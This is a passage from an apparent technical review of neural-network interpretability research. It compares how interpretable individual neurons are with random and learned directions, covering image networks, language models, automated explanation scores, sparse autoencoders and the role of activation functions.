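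A direction's strongest examples could also look coherent for reasons unrelated to training. Two nearly identical images get similar activations in almost any network, trained or not, so some similar images will stay clustered even when the weights are random. If directions in an untrained layer also had coherent strongest examples, the coherence would come partly from the images and not from anything the network had learned.

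### What survives of the 2013 finding

The observation that a random direction's strongest examples often share a recognisable theme holds up well. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same in a very different kind of network, and the cluster calculation explains why we should expect it in a layer that groups similar inputs together.

The test gives nearly the same result whether or not units are special, so finding no difference between units and random directions is not evidence that there is none. If training had given dogs their own unit, the images that activate that unit most strongly would all show dogs, but so would the top images for many random directions. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged part of this limit, writing that their analysis "does not explain the behavior on the rest of its domain".

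The claim that the space contains information about meaning is better supported, since we would expect coherent rows of images from a layer that places related images near each other. But this arrangement gives no reason to think that every direction through the space represents a concept.

The same objection applies to defending neurons by showing their strongest examples, as Girshick and colleagues did with 16 image regions per unit. Strongest examples are still a quick way to form a guess about a neuron. Shone and Dunlap used them this way. They chose neurons partly by their strongest passages, then tested them as detectors of harmful text, a test a neuron could fail even if those passages looked convincing.

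## Units against random directions in language models

Bau and colleagues could score a rotated layer because people had already outlined objects such as lamps and wheels in their photographs. Text has no comparable set of labels for everything a language model might represent, so language model researchers mostly test whether a written description, such as "legal terms", predicts a neuron's values on new text. This is harder than finding a theme in the examples that activate the neuron most strongly.

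Researchers can draw random directions in either the hidden layer of an MLP or the residual stream. In the hidden layer, a random direction is a mixture of neurons, and comparing it with a single neuron is the closest counterpart to the rotation test in image networks. In the residual stream, a random direction is a mixture of coordinates that the architecture does not single out. It would be unsurprising if those coordinates and random directions were equally interpretable, and this would be little evidence about neurons.

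### How an explanation score works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure at OpenAI. It uses three models: a subject model, which is the one under study, an explainer, which writes descriptions, and a simulator, which makes predictions from them. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps:

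1. The researchers run the subject model on 50,000 excerpts of text and record the neuron's value at every token.
2. They show the explainer some of the excerpts on which the neuron fires most strongly, with the value at each token, and it writes a short description.
3. They give the simulator the description and some excerpts without the values, and it predicts a value for each token.
4. They compute the correlation between the predicted and real values, which is the explanation score.

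Let aₜ be the real value at token t and sₜ the predicted one, with averages ā and s̄. The score is

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)²).

For example, suppose that the description is "legal terms" and the text is "the lawyer went to court":

| | the | lawyer | went | to | court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| predicted | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| real | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The score is about 0.85. The simulator found the right words but ranked their strengths in the wrong order. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions exactly half the size of the real values would still score 1. Squaring the score gives the share of the variation that the description accounts for, which is about 73% here.

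The procedure works for any direction v if the researcher replaces aₜ with ⟨f(xₜ), v⟩, the value along v at token t, and keeps the other steps the same.

The choice of excerpts for step 3 matters a great deal because most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain no firings. A neuron that fires on one token in 1,000 would fire less than once, on average, in 640 random tokens. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, computed on a mix of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activate the neuron. The random excerpts lower the score of a description so broad that it fits nearly any text.

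Bills and colleagues also had a stricter measure, the ablation score. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how far the model's output moved from its original output. They then replaced the activations with the neuron's average and measured the shift again. The score is

1 − (shift with predicted values) / (shift with the average).

If the average shifts the output by 0.02 and the predictions shift it by 0.005, the score is 0.75. This measure takes a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

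If neurons have clear meanings of their own, random directions should score badly. Suppose the n neurons of a layer vary independently and by equal amounts, and each has a perfect description. The correlation between neuron i's description and the activation along a random unit direction v is then vᵢ, the direction's weight on that neuron, which is typically about 1/√n in size. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, that is about 0.02, and a description of the neuron with the largest weight would score only about 0.08. Real neurons do not vary independently, since a passage about law or football raises the activations of many of them together. A description of such a passage can predict a random direction better than this calculation suggests.

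### A search that starts from random directions

Bills and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), using GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. OpenAI's summary of the project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, announced descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. Most descriptions scored poorly, and scores fell in deeper layers. In layer 10, neurons had an average top-and-random score of 0.147, and a description with that score accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Cammarata's figure of 1.7% comes from this project.

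A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple meaning, but it can also mean that the explainer or simulator performed poorly. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing how the neuron responded to them. The 2023 scores therefore do not reliably show how interpretable GPT-2 XL's neurons could be with better tools.

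Bills and colleagues then looked for directions that were easier to explain. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had the models describe it and predict its values, and adjusted the direction so that its real values fitted the predictions better. They repeated the process with a new description. The average top-and-random score reached 0.718, higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons.

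That gap is large, but the two scores come from different tasks. A neuron's axis is fixed, and the explainer has to find words for it. In the search, the direction also moves to fit the words. With the predictions s held fixed, the direction whose values correlate best with them is

v ∝ Σ⁻¹c,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the neurons and c lists each neuron's covariance with s. Linear regression gives the same answer when it predicts s from the neurons. Bills and colleagues moved the direction by small steps up the gradient, but each step pulls towards this solution. The search can therefore succeed whenever a weighted sum of neurons can recover a concept, even if nothing later in the network reads that sum.

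So the score of 0.718 supports part of the third view. Layer 10 contains directions that are much easier to describe than its typical neuron. But these directions were learned from random starting points, so their scores give no reason to think that an arbitrary mixture of neurons would score as high.

### Five kinds of direction in Pythia

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used the same kind of score to compare a sparse autoencoder's features with four alternatives. They mainly studied the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 coordinates. GPT-4 wrote each description from five fragments of 64 tokens. GPT-3.5 then predicted the values on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones, or 640 tokens in all. In the main comparison they scored 150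 directions of each kind:

| Kind of direction | Result in the residual stream |
|---|---|
| default axes | no more interpretable than random directions |
| random directions | clearly below the autoencoder's features, except in the last layers |
| PCA | below ICA |
| ICA | best of the four alternatives, and about level with the autoencoder in layer 4 |
| sparse-autoencoder features | far ahead in early layers, barely ahead in the final one |

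Scores varied widely between features. Among the first five in layer 1, one for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that predictions based on that description were slightly worse than chance.

One coordinate of the residual stream shows what a low score can look like. Cunningham and colleagues searched for the coordinate that best represented apostrophes. Apostrophes made up a large share of its strongest activations but accounted for very little of its middle and lower ones. Anyone who read only its strongest examples would have called it an apostrophe detector. The autoencoder had a feature that fired almost only on apostrophes, with weaker activations on similar tokens such as other punctuation.

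Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the autoencoder had an unfair advantage. Dictionaries with fewer features than the stream has coordinates scored about as well as larger ones, which suggests that the features didn't score well only because a large dictionary makes each one narrower. Bricken and colleagues' comparison may have that problem. The autoencoder may also benefit from setting weak values to zero, since a PCA direction is active on about half of all inputs. Cunningham and colleagues gave PCA and ICA a similar cut-off by letting only a limited number of directions be active at once, but this narrowed the gap in scores only slightly.

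Axes and random directions tied, as Szegedy and colleagues would have predicted, but this result comes from a numerical score and holds only for the residual stream.

### Why an earlier test gave a different answer

An earlier report on the same project, *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, found instead that the default axes in layer 2 of Pythia-70M's residual stream beat random directions by a wide margin on top-and-random scores. The default axes also scored higher than the MLP neurons and as high as the autoencoder's features.

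The report attributes this to how the score combines fragments. Some coordinates of the stream stay high throughout a passage, such as one made up mostly of numbers. The description "numeric values, sequences, and lists" is enough for telling such a passage from a random one, but not for predicting which tokens within it have the higher values.

A simple example shows how much this can inflate a score. Suppose that a coordinate averages 8 in the top fragments and 1 in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 inside each. The simulator predicts 8 for every token in a top fragment and 1 for every token in a random one. The averages lie 3.5 above and below the overall mean of 4.5, so the correlation is

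3.5 / √(3.5² + 1²) ≈ 0.96.

The description scores almost perfectly without predicting any variation inside a fragment. The learned features scored higher than every alternative on both top and random fragments when the two were scored separately.

The measure can also underrate directions that are rarely active. The random fragments must contain some variation in the direction's value. A random direction varies in nearly every fragment, so this requirement excludes few fragments. A rarely active feature varies only where something related to its meaning appears, so its "random" fragments are harder to tell apart from its top ones. The report found this effect when it added a threshold to the directions. The threshold removed noise within fragments, but it also made the two groups of fragments more alike. A rarely active neuron could score lower relative to a random direction for the same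 reason.

The conflict between the report and the later paper remains partly unexplained, because the paper also used top-and-random scores for its main comparison. The report tested a single layer and chose top fragments by their average value, which favours coordinates that stay high across a whole fragment. A few coordinates may also really differ from random directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that some coordinates of the residual stream reach extreme values, and Cunningham and colleagues came across such coordinates while looking for apostrophes. A few of these could raise one layer's average score even if most coordinates were not interpretable.

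Comparing features with random directions also does not test whether high scores depend on the model's training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and these often scored about as well as autoencoders trained on ordinary transformers. Learned features can therefore beat random directions partly because the autoencoder finds patterns in the text that survive in any network. The paper recommends using randomised baselines as a routine check and also measuring how abstract the features are.

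### Mixtures of neurons inside the MLP

The earlier report also tested the MLP hidden layer in layer 1 of Pythia-70M. This layer has 2,048 neurons, and the autoencoder had the same number of features, so neither set was larger. The learned features again scored higher than both neurons and random directions. One feature scored 0.38 with a description about dollar signs. It also fired on pounds and euros, so a description that covered other currencies would probably have scored higher.

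Even without their threshold, the features scored higher than neurons and random directions. Adding a threshold to random directions did not noticeably improve their top-and-random scores. PCA and ICA did no better than the neurons, although roughly the first 30 principal components were highly interpretable. The report concludes that concepts are "only weakly anchored to the neuron basis".

The researchers had not tested this kind of autoencoder on an MLP before, and they had difficulties with MLPs in their later work. In the 2023 paper, many learned MLP features were still more interpretable than neurons, but many others never fired. When an autoencoder had twice as many features as the layer had neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the features were active enough to score. The case for learned directions was therefore weaker in the middle and later MLPs than in the residual stream.

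*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found further signs that learned features mix many neurons. Only 4% of the features were each explained well by a single neuron, and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The other 92% had weights spread across many neurons. But it also reports that the neuron basis is privileged, based on its kurtosis measurements.

A researcher can also compute the kurtosis of a direction's activations, which needs no descriptions and no language model to judge them. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while a neuron that is usually quiet and occasionally fires strongly has a much higher one. Suppose that n independent neurons have equal variance and a kurtosis of 3 + κ. The value along a direction v then has kurtosis

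3 + κ(v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + … + vₙ⁴),

which for a random direction is about 3 + 3κ/n. If the neurons have a kurtosis of 103 and n is 2,048, a random direction has a kurtosis of only about 3.15. Mixing so many neurons nearly always hides the rare, strong firings of each one.

If the replication is right, neurons are special axes even though most learned features do not lie along them. But a neuron that fires rarely and strongly may not have a clear meaning, because it could be responding to several unrelated things. Cunningham and colleagues found only weak correlations (about 0.15 to 0.24) between a direction's explanation score and the kurtosis or skew of its values.

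### A newer model and new tests

The most recent evidence comes from Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, who in November 2026 studied the MLP neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, and its neurons have a more complex form than those of a ReLU network. Each neuron has two sets of weights, g and u, and computes

a = SiLU(⟨g, z⟩) · ⟨u, z⟩,

where z is the vector that the MLP reads from the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron's value can be strongly positive or strongly negative, which is why Cammarata counts two poles.

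Tigges and colleagues named three findings that would have counted against using neurons. Individual neurons might rarely play an identifiable role, with only directions or groups of neurons doing so. A neuron might reach extreme values on inputs too varied for a short description to cover. Or no description might be precise enough to predict when and how strongly a neuron fires.

inneratom-ai first tested how many neurons the model needs at once. At each token, they kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9% and had only modest effects on its abilities.

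It is possible to work out what the same rule would keep after a random rotation. A rotation preserves the length of the activation vector but makes every orientation equally likely. The 4,096 new values therefore look like draws from a normal distribution, even if only a few neurons were active before. The largest 7.8% of such draws, by absolute size, are those beyond about c = 1.76 standard deviations. Their share of the total squared length is

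2cφ(c) + 0.078 ≈ 0.38,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The rule would throw away about 62% of the squared length at every token. If a few strong neurons hold most of the length, the same rule loses much less in the original axes. Squared length is only a rough guide to loss, because some directions matter more than others to later layers. Still, it would be surprising if a rotated layer survived this treatment as well as the original did.

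The figure of 92.2% also leaves out the shared expert, an extra MLP that every token passes through and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is counted. This fits a shared expert of about 512 neurons, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) ≈ 0.18. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. The activity is therefore less sparse than the original figure suggests, though most neurons still contribute little at any one token.

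### Grouping a neuron's roles into modes

Tigges and colleagues next examined what each neuron does in the network. For each important firing, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and called the result a subcircuit. They grouped similar subcircuits into modes. A neuron has one mode if its firings involve much the same computation, even when the texts look unrelated. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

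This definition is sometimes less strict on neurons than a description of their inputs would be, because it can treat two different topics as one role if the model handles them in the same way. It is sometimes stricter, because it can separate two uses of the same word if different neurons are involved.

The small number of modes needs a control, because a method that sorts subcircuits into groups might find only a few groups for almost any direction. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in this analysis. These baselines use directions in the MLP's hidden layer, so they can be compared directly with neurons, whereas the random directions in Cunningham and colleagues' main comparison were mixtures of residual-stream coordinates.

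For the third test, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Tigges and colleagues used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text and to write new text that activates it. They also added two further tests, mode classification and simulation. Mode classification covers the separate roles of neurons that have more than one. In simulation, a model predicts the neuron's activations token by token, and the researchers replace the network's real activations with those predictions.

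The simulation test resembles the ablation score from 2023. Among strong activations, the predicted values reversed 73% of the damage from removing the neuron that the best possible simulation could have reversed. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible simulation would reverse 0.008 of that, a result of 73% would mean a recovery of about 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage.

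Even with this allowance, the result is stronger than a high correlation because it involves the neuron's effect on the model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had tested the best-scoring GPT-2 XL descriptions by both observation and intervention. It treated each description as a claim that the neuron carries the named concept through the network, and found little causal effect.

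### Differences between layers, models and measures

The studies are easier to compare by where the directions lay:

| Study and model | Space | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues, BERT | residual stream | coordinates and random directions gave the same illusion |
| Cunningham and colleagues, Pythia | residual stream | axes no more interpretable than random directions |
| *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, Pythia-70M | residual stream | axes beat random directions on top-and-random scores |
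| the same report | MLP hidden layer | learned features beat neurons and random directions |
| Bills and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | MLP hidden layer | a search from random directions reached 0.718, against 0.147 for neurons |
| Tigges and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MLP hidden layer | most neurons had one mode or one dominant mode |

In the residual stream, the axes generally have little or no advantage over random directions, and the one exception depends heavily on how the score combines fragments. This does not contradict Bau and colleagues, whose image units came from a layer with an activation function. Linsefors expects compression in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, so she would predict the same difference between the stream and layers with an activation function.

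For MLP neurons, kurtosis and the small share of activations that the model needs both suggest that the neuron axes differ from random directions. In the Pythia and GPT-2 XL results, some learned directions are easier to describe than the neurons. These findings are consistent with neurons being more interpretable than random directions, but not always the most interpretable directions available.

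The model also matters, though its effect is hard to isolate. In the 2023 study, explanation scores fell sharply as the subject model grew. But *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported an average score of 0.61 for automated descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a model about five times the size of GPT-2 XL, and 0.55 for descriptions by people. The trend in the 2023 study would suggest that neurons in such a model are nearly impossible to describe.

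This does not show that Llama's neurons are four times as interpretable as those in GPT-2 XL's layer 10. Choi and colleagues scored positive and negative activations separately, used 20 top excerpts for every five random ones, and trained a simulator for the task. They also generated many descriptions of each neuron and kept the best. For one neuron, five descriptions scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best one listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The five scores average 0.25, so a researcher who picked one description at random might have concluded that the neuron had no clear meaning.

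For a fair comparison, a random direction would need the same number of explanation attempts as a neuron. Extra attempts help most when a direction has a simple meaning that the explainer often misses, as it did with the "ab" neuron, and less when no simple description fits. The gap between neurons and random directions could therefore grow as explainers improve, and a small gap in 2023 would not rule out a large one now.

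A description of when a neuron fires can also miss what the neuron does, as Shone and Dunlap found with the "John" neuron. In a similar example from Cammarata, a tool reported unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the Titanic. Many of the seemingly unrelated firings came just before the word "boat", but the tool used only the preceding text.

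## Whether the activation function is what favours units

In language models, neurons that come straight after an activation function seem more interpretable than random directions, while residual stream coordinates mostly do not. This suggests that the activation function makes units more interpretable, but MLP layers and residual streams also differ in many other ways. A better test is to change the activation function, keep the rest of the network as similar as possible, and see whether units are still more interpretable than rotated axes.

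Godfrey, Brown and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. They worked out which changes of axes each activation function allows, and from this predicted that units would be more interpretable than rotated axes only in layers with certain activation functions.

### The changes of axes that ReLU allows

Let σ be an activation function that acts on each number in a vector x separately, and suppose that an invertible matrix A mixes those numbers first. Godfrey and colleagues ask whether some invertible matrix B, used after σ, has the same effect:

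σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x.

If applying an invertible matrix A before the activation function has the same effect as applying some invertible matrix B after it, then multiplying the next layer's weights by B⁻¹ cancels the change, and the network computes the same thing as before. The matrices A for which such a B exists make up the activation function's "intertwiner group".

| Activation function | Matrices A that pass the test |
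|---|---|
| none | every invertible matrix |
| ReLU | those that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number |
| Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero | the same as for ReLU |
| sigmoid, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1 | those that only reorder the units |

A two-unit layer shows why ReLU is so restrictive. If A swaps the units and doubles one of them, (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₂, 2x₁). A turns the sums (3, −1) into (−1, 6), and ReLU then gives (0, 6). Applying ReLU first gives (3, 0), which A turns into (0, 6). The order makes no difference, so A passes with B = A.

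If σ is ReLU and R is a 45-degree clockwise rotation, no matrix B satisfies σ(Rx) = Bσ(x) for every x. ReLU turns both (1, 0) and (1, −1) into (1, 0), so Bσ(x) must be the same for both. Rotating them first gives (0.71, −0.71) and (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0) and (0, 0). B would have to send (1, 0) to both of these vectors, which is impossible.

The same argument covers every other two-unit case. ReLU turns (1, −t) into (1, 0) for every t ≥ 0, so the result of applying A before ReLU cannot depend on t. If the first row of A is (p, q), the first unit's result is ReLU(p − qt). A negative q would make this grow with t. A positive q would make it zero for large t, and therefore for every t, which requires p ≤ 0. The vectors (−t, 1) give the same conditions with p and q exchanged. So neither p nor q can be negative, and they cannot both be positive. Each row of A therefore has one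 positive entry and one zero, so A only reorders and rescales the units.

Godfrey and colleagues prove a theorem that connects this group to the axes. Each unit i has a ray, the set of non-negative multiples of eᵢ. The matrices that pass the test for ReLU are exactly the invertible ones that map the set of these rays onto itself. Conversely, if every matrix in the group preserves some finite set of rays, each of those rays lies along the positive or negative side of an axis.

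In the two-unit example, A swaps the two axis rays, since it sends (1, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to (1, 0). But it sends the diagonal (1, 1) to (1, 2), and other rescalings send it to (1, 3), (1, 4) and so on, so no finite set of rays that includes the diagonal stays the same under all of these maps. ReLU therefore singles out the axes, and a layer without an activation function has nothing comparable that does so.

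The theorem describes the activation function, not the effect of training, so it doesn't show that concepts lie on axes. Godfrey and colleagues write only that it could potentially justify studying individual units. The theorem also doesn't account for how close an activation function is to linear. A Leaky ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.99 is almost the same as no activation function, yet it has the same group as ReLU. It would be surprising if training responded equally strongly to both.

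### Rotating before and after the activation function

Godfrey and colleagues first tested whether the difference between allowed and forbidden changes matters in real networks. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to about 87% accuracy, then multiplied one layer's weights and biases by either a random matrix from ReLU's group or a random rotation. This changes the sums just before ReLU acts on them. They froze the network up to that layer, trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data, and recorded the fall in accuracy, which they call the rotation penalty.

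Over ten trials, the penalty was much smaller for matrices from ReLU's group, which reorder and rescale units, than for rotations. This matches the algebra, since later layers can adapt to reordering and rescaling by changing their weights, but after a random rotation no change to the next layer's weights can restore the original computation for every input.

Rotating AlexNet's conv5 had barely reduced accuracy because that rotation came after the activation function, where the next layer could undo it. In the rotation-penalty experiment, the rotation comes before the activation function and the next layer receives σ(Qx), so ReLU removes different information than it would without the rotation. For example, ReLU normally turns the sums (1, −1) and (2, −2) into (1, 0) and (2, 0), which preserves how strongly the first unit fired. After a 45-degree clockwise rotation, ReLU turns both into (0,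 0), and later layers cannot distinguish them.

The penalty also depends on training. If the chosen layer still had normally distributed random weights, a random rotation would make no difference on average, because it would produce another equally likely set of weights. So training must have adjusted the sums computed by the lower layers to suit the axes on which ReLU acts. That makes the axes important to the computation, but people could still find the individual units hard to interpret.

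### Taking the activation function away

To measure interpretability, Godfrey and colleagues repeated the network dissection experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was an ordinary ResNet-50, in which each block computes a function g(x) of its input x, adds x, and applies ReLU to the sum, giving ReLU(x + g(x)). The second was a ResNet-50 without this last ReLU, so each block's output was x + g(x), but with the ReLUs inside g kept. The third was a ConvNeXt, a more recent design of similar size that also has no activation function on its block outputs.

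They rotated the block outputs by increasing amounts, using Bau and colleagues' partial rotations Q^α, and measured the share of axes that matched a labelled concept.

| Network | Activation function on block outputs | Share of interpretable axes as the rotation grows |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | falls |
| modified ResNet-50 | none | stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | none | rises |

The result from AlexNet also holds in the ordinary ResNet-50, which is a deeper network. In the modified version, individual units are no more interpretable than random directions. The modified network's accuracy on ImageNet was 76.1%, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50's, so the lack of alignment did not make it a worse classifier.

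This is the most direct evidence that the activation function matters, but it comes from one network of each kind and one measure. Godfrey and colleagues also trained the modified ResNet themselves but downloaded the ordinary one already trained. Some of the difference between the two could come from how each was trained or from chance.

The two networks without the final activation function also had far fewer interpretable units before any rotation. Their concepts might lie along particular directions that don't line up with single units, like the gender direction in word vectors. In that case, both the units and random axes would miss most of the concepts, and a rotation would change little. Or these layers might contain fewer of the concepts that network dissection can recognise, in any direction. Fitting learned directions to the layers and dissecting those too would help decide between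 the two explanations.

ConvNeXt's units did worse than rotated axes, which is harder to explain. If its axes were merely arbitrary, the two should have done about equally well. ConvNeXt even has other features that single out the axes, since each block begins by filtering every channel separately, and its usual training algorithm is a version of Adam.

One possible reason is that the measure counts interpretable axes and not distinct concepts. Suppose that a layer has 2,048 independent units, and that one of them detects sky and varies 100 times as much as each of the others. A random axis has a weight of about 1/√2048 ≈ 0.022 on the sky unit. The sky unit therefore contributes a standard deviation of about 2.2 to the axis's value, while all the other units together contribute about 1. The correlation between this axis and the sky unit is

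2.2 / √(2.2² + 1²) ≈ 0.91.

About half of the random axes have a positive weight on the sky unit, so hundreds of them could pass as sky detectors. The share of interpretable axes would rise, but the layer would not cover more concepts. This example is hypothetical, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found a few coordinates with extreme values in the residual streams of transformers, which also have no activation function.

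Inside the ResNet blocks, the share of interpretable axes also tended to rise with rotation. Godfrey and colleagues mention this for the modified network in their main text and for both networks in an appendix. The ordinary ResNet-50 has ReLUs inside its blocks, so a nearby activation function is evidently not enough to make units more interpretable than rotated axes. It may matter whether one measures a layer just before or just after the activation function. Godfrey and colleagues' theory also applies less neatly inside a block, because the block's input skips the layers there and is added to their output.

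### An activation function that penalises mixtures

ReLU treats the neuron axes differently from other directions, but it does little to prevent a layer from spreading a concept over several neurons. For example, a layer could represent a concept with one neuron, as (4, 0, 0, 0), or with four, as (2, 2, 2, 2). Both vectors have length 4, and ReLU changes neither.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed an activation function that treats them differently. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each number by its share of the total after exponentiation:

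SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but shrinks (2, 2, 2, 2) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), reducing its length from 4 to 1. A concept spread over four neurons therefore loses three quarters of its strength, while one on a single neuron keeps nearly all of it. If superposition relies on spreading concepts over neurons, SoLU should make it less effective.

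However, language models with SoLU performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU, which rescales each activation vector to a standard spread. With LayerNorm added, models with one to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed about as well as ordinary ones, which used GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

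The researchers then compared 60 neurons from each model in five pairs of models. For each neuron, one of the researchers saw about 20 passages on which it fired strongly and had one or two minutes to look for a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. Raters saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each one came from.

| Models | Ordinary activation function | SoLU with LayerNorm |
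|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The four smaller pairs together had 240 neurons of each kind, and the gap of 25 percentage points is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers, the gap is about five neurons out of 60, or roughly one standard error, which might be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts that a rater cannot recognise in two minutes.

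SoLU accounts for only part of the improvement. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. One rater was stricter about the ordinary neurons, judging only about 20% of them interpretable, compared with about 40% for the other raters, but all of them judged about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable.

The LayerNorm may also undo some of what SoLU achieves. Because it rescales the whole vector, it cancels the division in the SoLU formula, and the model behaves as if each number were xᵢ exp(xᵢ). Large values still dominate, because a 4 becomes about 15 times as large as a 2. But when no neuron fires strongly, the LayerNorm enlarges the small values that SoLU had shrunk. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this creates two tiers of concepts, a first tier with their own neurons and a second tier that are spread over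 many neurons and have an effect only when no first-tier neuron fires strongly.

They looked for the second tier in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. One of them sorted about a thousand examples at different levels of activation, taken before and after the LayerNorm. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm. The check was informal and not blinded. But if the suspicion is right, SoLU makes some concepts easier to find and hides others in weak activations, where someone who studies only the passages that activate each neuron most strongly will miss them.

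Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure because the raters had seen only strong activations. This is a particular problem for SoLU, which directly changes the balance between strong and weak activations. It could make neurons clearer at the strong activations raters see without making them equally clear across their whole range.

Bills and colleagues also report that models trained with different activation functions had higher explanation scores, so the effect is not limited to human raters. There are signs that SoLU changes what a layer represents as well as where. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, conjecture from experiments on small models that SoLU reduces the capacity of hidden layers. A layer that represents fewer or simpler concepts might be easier to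 interpret along any axes. The SoLU experiment did not test random directions, so it shows that the activation function affects how interpretable units are, but not that it increases their advantage over random directions.

### Moving the special axes

If the activation function makes the axes special, then applying it along other axes should move the alignment too. Bird (2025) tested this in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* with small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The tanh activation function normally squeezes each unit's value to between −1 and 1. Bird instead applied tanh along a chosen set of directions, most of which did not coincide with the units. One network had 24 units and 48 chosen directions.

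Bird avoided other components that might favour particular axes, including Adam and normalisation steps. The chosen layer came just before the network's first activation function, so tanh could not have pushed the layer's values towards any axis directly. Any alignment had to come from training, as the earlier weights adapted to the function applied to their output.

To measure alignment, Bird swept a cone with a half-angle of about 26 degrees through the planes between pairs of axes and counted the activation vectors inside it. After training, the vectors clustered around the directions on which tanh acted or, in some networks, around directions between them. The same sweep showed almost no clustering around the original units or random axes. Before training, the vectors did not cluster around the tanh directions either. So units are special in ordinary networks because the activation function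 acts along them, not because they are the layer's coordinates.

In a follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird removed the special axes altogether by replacing tanh with a version that treats every direction alike:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖.

This function changes the length of x but never its direction. For a vector along a single unit's axis, it gives the same result as ordinary tanh. The two differ elsewhere. For the vector (2.12, 2.12), ordinary tanh gives (0.97, 0.97), and the symmetric version gives (0.70, 0.70).

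Bird trained five autoencoders with each function on CIFAR photographs, keeping everything else the same. With ordinary tanh, activations in the 18-unit layer clustered tightly around certain directions, mostly the axes or the diagonals between them. With the symmetric version, they spread much more smoothly, with no consistent bias towards the axes. Leaky ReLU and a symmetric counterpart differed in a similar way.

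In a deeper autoencoder, the symmetric networks formed some clusters, but these were not aligned with the axes. A layer can therefore group related inputs without using its units to do it. Researchers would most need learned directions in such a case. A few of Bird's plots for symmetric networks seem to show slight alignment with the axes. Bird attributes this to how the method combines planes that share an axis, because the same pattern appeared after rotating the measurement axes.

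These experiments isolate the activation function better than the comparison of ResNets does, but the networks are tiny and the main measure is where activations cluster, not what they mean. In the first study, Bird also looked at a few hand-picked directions. Some seemed to respond to sea and sky, vehicles, or eyes, but others showed no such pattern, and Bird calls the interpretations subjective. Nobody has yet given a large network a symmetric activation function and then scored its units and random directions against labelled concepts.

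The beams along the diagonals depend on the activation function as much as the beams along the axes do, but no single unit corresponds to a concept on a diagonal. An activation function can therefore affect the arrangement of a layer's activations without making single units easier to interpret.

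## Choosing a fair control, and what a win over random directions proves

Units score higher than random directions in several layers that have an activation function. Researchers can use such a result to support three claims, each of which needs different evidence:

- **Units beat the average direction.** A randomly chosen unit is more interpretable than a randomly chosen direction.
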